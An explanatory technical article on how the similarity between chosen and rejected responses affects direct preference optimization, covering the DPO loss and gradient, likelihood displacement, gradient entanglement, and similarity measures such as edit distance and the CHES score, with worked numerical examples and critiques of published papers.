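# How similarity between chosen and rejected responses shapes direct preference optimization

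## How DPO learns from a pair of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, a chosen response that a human or a judge model preferred, and a rejected response. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers still use it, and both *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe training that includes a DPO stage.

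The DPO loss depends on the relative probabilities of the two responses, so it falls whenever the gap between them widens. The gap can widen in ways that nobody intended, and how it widens depends largely on how similar the two responses are.

### The model before DPO, and the pairs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. Researchers work with log-probabilities because the probability of a whole response is usually tiny. For example, a log-probability of −40 corresponds to a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁸.

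Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to raise the log-probability of good responses without comparing responses. They then freeze a copy of the resulting model to serve as the reference model, and DPO measures all change against it. The model that DPO trains normally starts as an identical copy of the reference model.

Both responses in a pair can come from the model being trained. Researchers call such pairs on-policy, because "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for that model. For *OffSeeker* (2026), a system for research tasks, the developers had the SFT model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst, which gave them about 21,000 pairs after filtering. Off-policy pairs come from other models, people or an existing dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via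 Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 260,000 pairs in Olmo 3's preference data, including 125,000 off-policy pairs that set a response from Qwen3-32B against one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

Offline pairs stay fixed during training, but they are not necessarily off-policy. OffSeeker's pairs are offline, but the model generated them itself, so they start on-policy and gradually become less so as training changes the model. Some researchers therefore generate new pairs between rounds of training.

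Whether on-policy pairs work better seems to depend on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a model's own responses with those in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and used the same judge model to label both. One round on its own responses raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by 9.5 points, against 3.1 points for UltraFeedback. For Zephyr-7B the order reversed, 5.6 points against 12.7. (The experiment does not isolate authorship. A weak model's own responses are also likely to be worse responses.)

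If the response pairs came from an unavailable model, there is no matching SFT model to serve as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues faced this problem with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues that each end in two responses from an unknown language model. They first fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on only the chosen responses and used the result as the reference, so that it would at least resemble the model that wrote the responses.

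### The loss

DPO starts from the RLHF objective. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model, which scores responses, to human comparisons. They then train the language model to earn a high reward r(x, y) for its response y to prompt x, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β is a positive number that the developer sets. This problem has an exact solution:

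π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability of y under the reference model, π_opt is the best possible model, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over all possible responses. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

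The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is σ(difference of their rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two Z(x) terms cancel. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model under training, π, in the place of π_opt and asked for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

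loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. The margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, so the loss is −log σ(margin). The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the margin is zero, and it falls towards zero as the margin grows.

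Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, works through an example with β = 0.1. The chosen response has a log-probability of −15.3 under the model and −16.1 under the reference, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The rejected response has log-probabilities of −12.8 and −12.5, so its implicit reward is −0.03. The margin is therefore 0.11 and the loss is 0.64. The model is still about twelve times more likely to produce the rejected response, but the margin is positive because it measures how the log-probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, not which response is more probable.

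DPO margins and values of β are not always comparable across papers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "DPO margin" for the quantity before multiplication by β, so at β = 0.1 its margins are ten times larger than margins that include β. Values of β are comparable only between losses of the same form. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Olmo 3's developers used 5, but their loss divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens, so the effective multiplier for a 1,000-token response is 0.005.

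### The gradient for one pair

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the vector that records how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. For one pair the chain rule gives it in two steps. Write m for the margin. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The gradient of m itself is β(∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)), because the reference model is frozen and its terms are constants. Multiplied together:

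∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) )

Gradient descent steps against this vector, so the minus sign in front disappears from the update. (Rafailov and colleagues give this form in their main text. Their appendix prints the two responses the wrong way round inside σ.)

The factor σ(−m) is a single number called the gradient weight. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero, rises towards 1 for a pair that the model orders wrongly, and approaches zero as the margin grows. A pair that the model already separates well therefore barely changes the model. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important. When they trained with an older objective that pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down without this weight, the model's summaries of forum posts degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

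The bracket is the difference between two gradients. ∇log π(y⁺|x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, and ∇log π(y⁻|x) is the same for the rejected response. DPO moves along the first and against the second, and the weight scales the step without changing its direction. Whatever the two gradients have in common cancels. If both responses open with the same ten words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly, because the model computes the same probabilities for them in both. If the two responses are identical, the weight stays at 0.5 and the update is zero.

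Taken alone, one term in the bracket raises the probability of the chosen response, and the other lowers that of the rejected one. Their sum need not do both, because the same parameters produce both probabilities, and a step that lowers the rejected response's probability can also lower the chosen one's. Textbook accounts, including Roitman's, therefore go too far when they conclude from the bracket that DPO does both.

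### A wider gap with both probabilities lower

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −42, and training lowers them to −45 and −55. The chosen response is now about 150 times less probable, but the rejected one is more than 400,000 times less probable, so the gap between their log-probabilities has grown from 2 to 10. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.3, which gives a margin of 0.8. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.37, just as it could have if the chosen response had become more probable.

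Other end points give exactly the same loss:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Loss at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −45 | −55 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −36 | −46 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Both rise | −30 | −40 | 10 | 0.37 |

Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities doesn't change the loss. The gradient weight is also the same in the last three rows, so DPO has no built-in correction that would move the second row towards the third.

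This is consistent with the derivation, in which a given reward has one best model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each set of equivalent rewards corresponds to a single model, but their proof fixes the overall level by requiring the probabilities of all possible responses to sum to one. A real dataset contains only two, or perhaps a few more, of the astronomically many possible responses to a prompt. If both responses in a pair lose probability, that probability goes to responses that appear in no pair, and the loss does not include those responses. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this underspecification "likelihood underdetermination" and traces it to a simplification of the penalty term.

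In practice, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can rise together or fall together. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tracked both during training on Reddit post summaries. They rose in one case and fell in another, and the gap between them widened in each. The joint fall is better known, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". This drop is not necessarily harmful, since the probability may go to responses that are just as good.

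### Similarity, quality gap and current margin

Papers on preference data often describe pairs as "hard", "contrastive" or "close". These words can refer to any of three properties, which vary independently.

Similarity can be measured on the text, by counting the edits that turn one response into the other, or on the model's representations, by comparing embeddings, the vectors that the model computes while reading the responses. The quality gap is the difference between the scores that a human, a judge model or a reward model gives the two responses. The current margin, m in the formulas above, depends on both the pair and the model, so it can change during training.

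Suppose the prompt is "Show that x² − 6x + 10 is positive for every real x." The chosen response is "x² − 6x + 10 = (x − 3)² + 1, and a square is never negative, so the expression is at least 1." The rejected response is identical except that it has (x + 3)² instead of (x − 3)². The responses differ by one character, but a grader who marks proofs as valid or invalid gives the chosen response full marks and the rejected one none, so the pair is very similar and has a large quality gap.

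Two responses can be dissimilar but close in quality. For the prompt "What can I cook with chickpeas and spinach?", one response might describe a curry with cumin and tomatoes, and the other a cold salad with lemon and feta. The two share almost no phrases, but a judge might score them 7.5 and 7.4.

At the start of training, both pairs have a margin of zero, because the model is still identical to its reference, and both have a gradient weight of 0.5. The loss uses only the label for which response won, not the size of the quality gap, so a narrow win for the curry counts as much as a valid proof's win over an invalid one. At the first step, the two pairs' gradients differ only in the bracketed term, which depends on the responses and the model.

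Papers regularly conflate these properties. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select pairs with a small margin, call them difficult, and describe the two responses as "more similar in terms of the model's reward assignments". Two responses can have similar scores even when their texts differ. The curry and the salad, for example, may well have a margin near zero after a full round of training. The margin they compute also usually comes from a different model that has already gone through preference training. This is more or less necessary, because the model about to be trained would give every pair a margin of zero. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) makes a related conflation. It argues that better prompts increase the expected margin and treats the larger reward gaps in its data as consistent with this, although those gaps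 are a property of the dataset and the margin has to come from training.

When people build datasets, pairs with a larger quality gap also tend to be less similar, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses across 21 datasets and found that the size of the gap strongly predicted how well the trained model performed, until widening it further brought no more improvement. But a response from a much weaker model is likely to differ in wording and length as well as in quality. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, cite two papers in which larger gaps helped and two in which moderate gaps did better. They also found that improving the chosen responses while holding the gap constant improved the trained model, which suggests that the absolute quality of the chosen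 response matters too.

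## Why the chosen response can lose probability when the two are similar

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing a model before and after preference training. Suppose that training has lowered the loss. Displacement has occurred for a pair if

log π_after(y⁺|x) < log π_before(y⁺|x)

and it has occurred for a dataset if the average of log π(y⁺|x) over all its pairs has fallen. There is no threshold, so a fall of 0.01 counts just as a fall of 40 does. The rejected response has no part in the definition.

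In the dataset version, long responses dominate the average because a log-probability is a sum over tokens. For example, if one 500-token response loses 0.1 per token, its total loss of 50 outweighs the gains of 49 short responses that gain 1 each. The dataset then counts as displaced even though 98% of its chosen responses became more probable.

### One training step on one pair

The gradient of the DPO loss shows when the chosen response loses probability, at least for one small step on one pair. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses (w and l stand for winner and loser). A step of gradient descent with learning rate η then moves the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C = ηβσ(−m) is positive.

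For a small step, the change in any smooth function is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the step. (The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other, and ⟨a, a⟩ is the squared length ‖a‖².) Applied to the two log-probabilities, this gives

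change in chosen log-probability ≈ C( ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C( ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖² )

The first line includes the rejected response's gradient and the second includes the chosen response's gradient, so the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement. It affects every loss built on the difference between the two log-probabilities. Some of these losses multiply the two gradients by different factors, which changes the conditions below.

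Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. So the gap widens, as the loss intends, but what happens to each response separately depends on where the inner product lies:

| Inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ | Chosen | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below both ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Above ‖g_w‖², below ‖g_l‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Above ‖g_l‖², below ‖g_w‖² | Rises further | Rises |

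A fourth outcome, in which the chosen response becomes less likely and the rejected one more likely, is impossible. It would require an inner product larger than both squared lengths, but an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths.

Take ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and C = 0.01. With these lengths the inner product can be at most 6.

| Inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
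| 1 | +0.03 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| 5 | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.01 |

The more the two gradients agree, the less the gap grows in one step. That might seem to make similar pairs harmless, since they hardly move the model. But the gradient weight stays near 0.5 until the margin has grown, so training keeps pushing on such a pair, and each unit of gap costs the chosen response more. At an inner product of 5, the chosen response loses a third of a unit of log-probability for every unit of gap, and at 6 it loses two units. (The gradients change during training, so these rates don't hold for long.)

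Even when the gradients point in similar directions, the chosen response loses probability only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one. Specifically, the cosine of the angle between them must exceed ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖. If the gradients have the same length, the chosen response can't fall, however similar the pair. With ‖g_w‖² = ‖g_l‖² = 9 and an inner product of 8.9, for example, the chosen response gains 0.001 and the rejected one loses 0.001. Similarity reduces how much longer the rejected gradient has to be. At a cosine of 0.2 it must be more than five times as long, but at 0.95 a little over 5% longer is enough.

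Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response's gradient often has the larger norm. This could happen because the rejected response is longer, so more tokens contribute to its gradient, or because the model already predicts many of the chosen response's tokens with near certainty, and such tokens contribute almost nothing. So SFT on the chosen responses, a common step before DPO, probably reduces the norm of g_w and makes displacement easier to trigger.

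### Measured inner products

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, computed the inner product for pairs in the UltraFeedback test set, using Llama 3-8B after SFT. It was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. For 81.7%, it was below ‖g_l‖², so a step on any one of these pairs alone would lower the rejected response's probability.

These two figures partly sort the pairs into the three cases. In about 28.6% of pairs, the inner product is zero or less, so the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. In about 18.3%, both become more likely. In the remaining 53.1%, the inner product is positive and the rejected response becomes less likely, but the chosen response could become more or less likely. Determining which would require comparing the inner product with ‖g_w‖², which Yang and colleagues did not compute.

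The averages are less alarming than the 71.4% figure. The mean inner product is a bit under a fifth of the mean ‖g_l‖², assuming that the SFT model was also the reference model, which makes the gradient weight 0.5. If a pair had exactly those average values, g_w would have to be less than half as long as g_l for its chosen response to lose probability. Yet after full DPO training on this dataset, Yang and colleagues found that the average log-probability of chosen responses had fallen, even on the test set. The pairs probably vary widely, and the fall probably also comes in part from effects that a single step on a single pair leaves out.

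Some pairs in UltraFeedback are almost the same sentence, because different language models answered the same prompt and GPT-4 picked the better answer. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the chosen response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another, both responses are "Female". Yang and colleagues expect such semantic similarity to be the reason for positive inner products, which is plausible for the pair about Dan. But identical responses give no update, so the second pair can't displace any probability.

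### Two responses that differ in one token

A case with no shared text helps show why shared text makes gradients agree. Yuan and colleagues analyze responses of one token each, for a model in which only the last layer can change and M tokens are equally likely. The inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients is then −‖h‖²/M, where h is the hidden embedding, the vector from which the model predicts the next token. It is negative because raising the chosen token's probability lowers the probability of every other token, including the rejected one. Both gradients have squared length ‖h‖²(M − 1)/M, so training raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected token's.

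This result doesn't always hold in real models. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters of several models on single-token responses and found large drops in the chosen token's probability, so a chosen response can lose probability even when it is short and shares no tokens with the rejected one.

Now take the two proofs from earlier, which are identical except for one sign. Yuan and colleagues have a theorem for pairs of this shape, with one differing token somewhere before the end. It treats the logits, the scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities, as freely adjustable numbers at each position, so there is no network in it. After one DPO step, the chosen response's tokens change as follows, with every figure multiplied by C:

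- Tokens before the difference don't change.
- The differing token rises by 1 + p(rejected token) − p(chosen token), which is never negative. (The formula in the paper's main text has the two probabilities the wrong way round. The appendix has it right.)
- Identical tokens after the difference fall, provided that each is likelier after the chosen token than after the rejected one, and that every other token in the vocabulary is less likely there.

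The identical tokens become less probable in the chosen response even though the loss does not reward this. DPO pushes the probability of each of them up in the chosen response and down in the rejected response. The two contexts differ by one token, so both pushes act on much the same parameters, and the downward push is stronger.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model gives the next shared token a probability of 0.8 after the chosen token and 0.6 after the rejected one, with the rest split equally between the other two tokens. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 − p for the token itself and −p for every other token. The chosen gradient is therefore (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), and the rejected gradient, which DPO subtracts, is (0.4, −0.2, −0.2). Their squared lengths are 0.06 and 0.24, and their inner product is 0.12. The rejected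 gradient is longer because the shared token is less predictable after the rejected token. As in the second row of the first table, the shared token's log-probability falls by 0.06 per unit step in the chosen response and by 0.12 in the rejected one.

Suppose also that at the differing position the chosen token has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.3. The chosen response gains 0.8 there. If every later token loses 0.06, a shared suffix of thirteen tokens loses 0.78 and one of fourteen loses 0.84, so the whole response gains slightly in the first case and loses slightly in the second. The model still learns which sign is right, but it becomes less likely to write the rest of the proof in those words.

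### How much the theorem assumes

The direction of the result depends on the assumption about the suffix, which Yuan and colleagues took from earlier work. If the shared tokens were more likely after the rejected token, and all the alternatives less likely, the same calculation would show the shared tokens' probabilities rising. The assumption is reasonable for the proofs, since a correct square makes the correct continuation more predictable. It is much less obviously reasonable for two words that fit a sentence equally well. Taken literally, it is also very strict, because it has to hold for every token in the vocabulary at every later position.

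The theorem gives the two contexts separate logits, but the proof also applies the same combined update to both. If the logits were updated separately, the shared token in the chosen response would receive only its own upward push and would gain 0.06. A real model falls between these two cases because it computes both contexts' predictions with the same weights but from different hidden embeddings. In the three-token example, the chosen response's token loses probability if more than half of the push from the rejected context carries over. The number of shared tokens therefore only roughly indicates whether the chosen response will lose probability, and Razin and colleagues base their CHES score on hidden embeddings instead of counting edits.

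When the logits are free parameters, an update at one position doesn't affect any other, so the probabilities of the tokens before the difference don't change. In an actual network, they can. Those tokens' own contributions to the DPO gradient cancel, but the update from the differing token still changes weights that the model uses to predict them. Yuan and colleagues calculate this effect in an appendix, for responses that differ only in their last token and a model in which only the last layer can change. The shared prefix adds the same amount, which can be positive or negative, to the change in each response's log-probability. If that amount is negative and large enough to outweigh the gain at the last token, both responses become less likely. If it is large and positive, both become more likely. Yuan and colleagues expect the two responses to move together more often when the prefix is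 longer.

### A test with four response formats

Yuan and colleagues checked these ideas on GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. The prompts were tweets with a clearly positive or negative sentiment, such as "1 week to my Birthday!". The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected response the opposite one. After SFT, they ran DPO on versions of the dataset that differed only in how the label was phrased:

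| Format | Chosen response | Shared tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single token | Positive. | No shared words |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | One word after the label |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Five words after the label |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Words on both sides |

The chosen response's log-probability rose only in the single-token format, where the cosine between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses quickly became negative and stayed negative. It fell in the short-suffix format, where the cosine was positive, and fell further in the long-suffix format, where the cosine was higher still. In one example from the prefix-and-suffix format, the token-level gradients of "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those of identical tokens in the two responses had much higher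 cosines, some close to 1.

This is good evidence for the qualitative explanation that the differing token pushes the two responses' probabilities apart while the shared tokens make them move together. It is weaker evidence about the effect of sharing alone, because the formats with more shared tokens also have longer responses. No format had long responses with little in common, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of overlap from that of length.

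The experiment also fails as a test of the exact condition. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the inner product never crossed the threshold in the two suffix formats, so the one-step formula predicts that the chosen response should have gained probability in both. Instead, it lost probability. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose, which may be right. Another possible explanation is that the formula treats each pair in isolation, while every pair in a format ended with the same words, so a training step on one tweet also affects the suffix for all the others. It is also unclear whether the theorem's assumption held. Each label is correct for some tweets, so there's no strong reason for "based on my judgement" to be much more likely after the right label than after the wrong one.

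### Curves for 7B and 8B models

For their runs on Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on human comparisons from the TL;DR dataset. They trained for one epoch at β = 0.1, without SFT on the summaries first, and used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. On the evaluation set, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose and fell nearly in step, and with DPO both tended to fall over the run.

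Positive inner products between the gradients of the chosen and rejected summaries would make their probabilities move together. The two summaries in a pair describe the same post, so it would be surprising if their gradients had nothing in common. But the curves would look similar if training moved the model away from the general style of these summaries, which other models and people wrote. All of the summaries would then become less probable, regardless of the similarity within each pair. An average over the evaluation set can't distinguish between these two explanations.

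These curves are also hard to read as a test of the formula because the model never trains on the evaluation pairs. The term ‖g_w‖², through which a chosen response raises its own probability, is therefore absent, and every change in a held-out response's probability is a side effect of training on other prompts. The curves confirm that both probabilities can fall together in models of ordinary size as well as tiny ones, but they provide little evidence about the cause.

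### Correlated and unrelated responses

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) examined these side effects more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They prepared four responses to each of 64 prompts. GPT-4o wrote a chosen response and a contrasting rejected one. It also wrote an independent response, which people then edited so that it differed from both in meaning and style. The fourth, the correlated response, was the chosen one with small manual changes such as synonyms, rephrasings and different punctuation. The loss used only the chosen and rejected responses.

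They first took one gradient step on a single pair, measured how the probabilities of responses to that prompt changed, and repeated this for every pair, starting from the same model each time. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The probability of the independent response hardly changed. The correlated response became noticeably more likely, although it appeared in no training pair.

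The one-step argument accounts for all of this. For any third response z with gradient g_z, the change in log-probability is approximately C(⟨g_z, g_w⟩ − ⟨g_z, g_l⟩). A light rewrite of the chosen response has a gradient close to g_w, so its log-probability rises with that of the chosen response. For an unrelated response, the two inner products are about equal or both near zero, so they nearly cancel.

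Then they took one step on all 64 pairs together. This time many of the chosen responses fell. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to "semantic spillover", meaning that the update for one pair changes similar responses in other pairs. In the notation above, the chosen response of pair i changes by about

Σ_j C_j( ⟨g_w,i , g_w,j⟩ − ⟨g_w,i , g_l,j⟩ )

where j runs over every pair in the batch. Only the term with j = i belongs to the pair itself. Suppose that this term is +0.03, as in the dissimilar pair from the earlier example, and that each of the other 63 pairs contributes −0.001 because its rejected response happens to resemble this chosen one in tone or layout. The total is then −0.033. So a pair with two quite different responses can suffer displacement because of similarity elsewhere in the dataset.

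The explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues didn't isolate it, since they report no comparison between a batch of related pairs and a batch of unrelated ones. Their batch update, as written, also sums the 64 gradients without dividing by 64. If they implemented it that way at the same learning rate, the batch step was much larger than the single-pair steps, and a first-order argument becomes unreliable for larger steps.

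The single-pair result doesn't show that pairs are safe in isolation, either. GPT-4o wrote the rejected responses to contrast with the chosen ones, so the gradient condition already gives the desired outcome for these pairs. This experiment didn't include training on a chosen response paired with its near copy. Kim and colleagues have a theorem in which the chosen response's probability always rises after a step on one pair, but its proof keeps only each response's own squared gradient and drops the products between the gradients of different responses, which make displacement possible. The theorem also implies that the probability of a response that appears in no pair doesn't change, but the probabilities of their own correlated responses did change.

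Razin and colleagues' experiments with a single prompt show that displacement can occur without any other pairs to cause it. Their theory shows that additional pairs can make the chosen response's probability fall further. This can happen when one prompt's chosen response is another's rejected response and, more surprisingly, when the preferences for the two prompts have no responses in common. In an ordinary training run, similarity within pairs and interference between them could therefore both lower the average probability of chosen responses, and the drop alone doesn't show which is responsible.

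### Beyond the first step

The conditions on the inner product apply only to a single step, because both gradients change after each update. A pair can therefore begin with its chosen response gaining probability and cross into the second case later. As the rejected response's tokens become less probable, g_l tends to lengthen, by the reasoning above. Measurements at the start of training, like those of Yang and colleagues, could therefore understate how many pairs end up displaced. But a pair that crosses late has a smaller gradient weight, so it has less influence on the model.

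The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate of the update using that coordinate's recent gradients, so the actual step no longer points along g_w − g_l. Such a step isn't guaranteed to widen the gap for a given pair. The right quantity to compare would be an inner product that accounts for the rescaling, and it could rank pairs differently from the plain inner product.

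## How to measure which pairs are too similar

The exact one-step test for displacement compares the inner product of the two responses' gradients with the squared length of the chosen response's gradient. Running it on a dataset requires a backward pass for every response, and each pass produces a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters, about eight billion for Llama-3-8B. Researchers have therefore tried measures that take less computation. Three of the four below need a forward pass, in which the model processes the text without computing gradients.

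| Measure | Computation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalized edit distance | The fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one response into the other, divided by length | No model needed |
| Last-embedding similarity | The inner product of the two vectors that the model computes after reading each whole response | One forward pass over the dataset |
| CHES score | The inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum | One forward pass over the dataset |
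| Likelihood gap | The absolute difference between the two log-probabilities under the reference model | One forward pass, which DPO needs anyway |

### Edit distance and last-embedding similarity

Razin and colleagues trace the use of edit distance to Pal and colleagues (2024), who showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. Edit distance takes very little compute and is the same for every model. The two proofs that differ in one sign are each 93 characters long, so their normalized edit distance is 1/93, or about 0.01.

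Edit distance doesn't reflect meaning. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this isn't something I'm willing to assist with" are both refusals, but they count as very different because they share so little wording. If the distance counts tokens, any two different one-token responses are at the maximum distance of 1, so "No" is as far from "Never" as it is from "Yes".

Last-embedding similarity depends on the model, but it uses only one vector per response. Razin and colleagues define this as the vector after the complete response, which the model uses to predict what comes next, such as an end-of-text marker. The vector therefore has little or no direct role in the probability of the response itself. They included the measure as a natural candidate for comparison because they knew of no property other than edit distance that anyone had linked to displacement, so it is a fairly weak baseline.

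Both measures also stay the same if the chosen and rejected labels are swapped, but the swap can change whether displacement occurs. In the one-step formula, the chosen response loses probability only if its gradient is shorter than the rejected response's, so at most one of the two labelings can lower the chosen response's probability, and neither measure can be used to identify which one.

### Deriving the CHES score

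The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score comes from a theorem about how fast the chosen response's log-probability changes during training. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the current hidden embedding with that token's unembedding. For the theorem, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embeddings and unembeddings as freely adjustable parameters, which leaves out the network that computes the hidden embeddings, and take the limit of very small training steps.

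The model predicts the k-th token of the chosen response from the hidden embedding h⁺_k, and the k-th token of the rejected response from h⁻_k. The prediction error at each position is a vector, as in the earlier three-token example, with entry 1 − p for the token that actually comes next and −p for every other token.

The gradient with respect to the unembeddings is a sum over positions, and each position contributes the product of its prediction error and its hidden embedding. When two such gradients are multiplied together, every pair of positions therefore contributes the inner product of their errors times the inner product of their embeddings. For a single training pair whose responses start with different tokens, the theorem states that the chosen log-probability falls faster (or rises more slowly) the larger this quantity is:

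Σ_k Σ_j α⁻_kj ⟨h⁺_k , h⁻_j⟩ − Σ_k Σ_j α⁺_kj ⟨h⁺_k , h⁺_j⟩

The coefficient α⁻_kj is the inner product of the prediction errors at position k of the chosen response and position j of the rejected one. In α⁺_kj, both positions are in the chosen response. All coefficients lie between −2 and 2. The expression is the unembeddings' contribution to ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_w‖². That difference must be positive for the chosen response to lose probability in one step.

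Razin and colleagues computed the coefficients for three models on two datasets and found that, on average, over 69% were positive. They then set every coefficient to one. The double sums collapse into products of simple sums, and with H⁺ and H⁻ for the summed hidden embeddings of the two responses, the result is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the chosen response's embeddings add up to (3, 1), so ‖H⁺‖² = 10. If the rejected response's embeddings add up to (4, 2), the inner product is 14 and the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If they add up to (1, 3), the inner product is 6 and the score is 6 − 10 = −4. Training on the first pair is therefore more likely to lower the chosen response's probability.

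CHES differs from ordinary similarity, although Razin and colleagues describe a higher score as greater similarity. Two identical responses score exactly 0, less than the 4 of the first pair. If the rejected response's sum were (6, 2), which is twice the chosen response's sum and so points in the same direction, the score would be 10. The score also depends on which response is labeled as chosen. Swapping the labels in the first pair, so that (4, 2) is the chosen response's sum and (3, 1) the rejected one's, gives 14 − 20 = −6. The scores for the two labelings always add up to −‖H⁺ − H⁻‖², here −2, so they can't both be positive. This matches the one-step result that at most one labeling can lower the chosen response's probability.

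### What the simplification discards

Setting the coefficients to one removes the effect of the model's predictions from the original expression. A token that the model predicts with near certainty has coefficients close to zero in that expression, but in CHES it counts as much as a token to which the model assigns low probability.

Setting both coefficients to one loses the most information when the two responses are almost identical. In the three-token example, the chosen token had a probability of 0.5 at the point where the responses differ, and the rejected token had 0.3. Both responses have the same hidden embedding there because the preceding text is the same. The true coefficients are α⁺ = 0.38 and α⁻ = −0.42, and their difference, 0.8, is the chosen token's gain. With both coefficients set to one, the difference is zero, so the score omits this gain.

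The same happens to the loss in the shared suffix, where CHES treats the coefficients as equal although they were 0.06 for the chosen response with itself and 0.12 for the chosen with the rejected. If the hidden embeddings stay nearly the same after the differing token, the pair scores close to zero whether the chosen response is about to gain or lose probability. CHES is therefore probably a poor guide for datasets in which most pairs differ by a single word or sign, such as proofs with one planted error.

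The theorem also contains terms that CHES leaves out. One is never negative and pushes the chosen response's probability up. Another depends on the unembeddings of the first tokens where the responses differ, and it can push the probability down. When each response is a single token, both have the same hidden embedding, the one that follows the prompt, so CHES is zero for every pair. It therefore can't explain why, in the single-token experiments by Razin and colleagues, the chosen token's probability dropped more for some pairs than for others.

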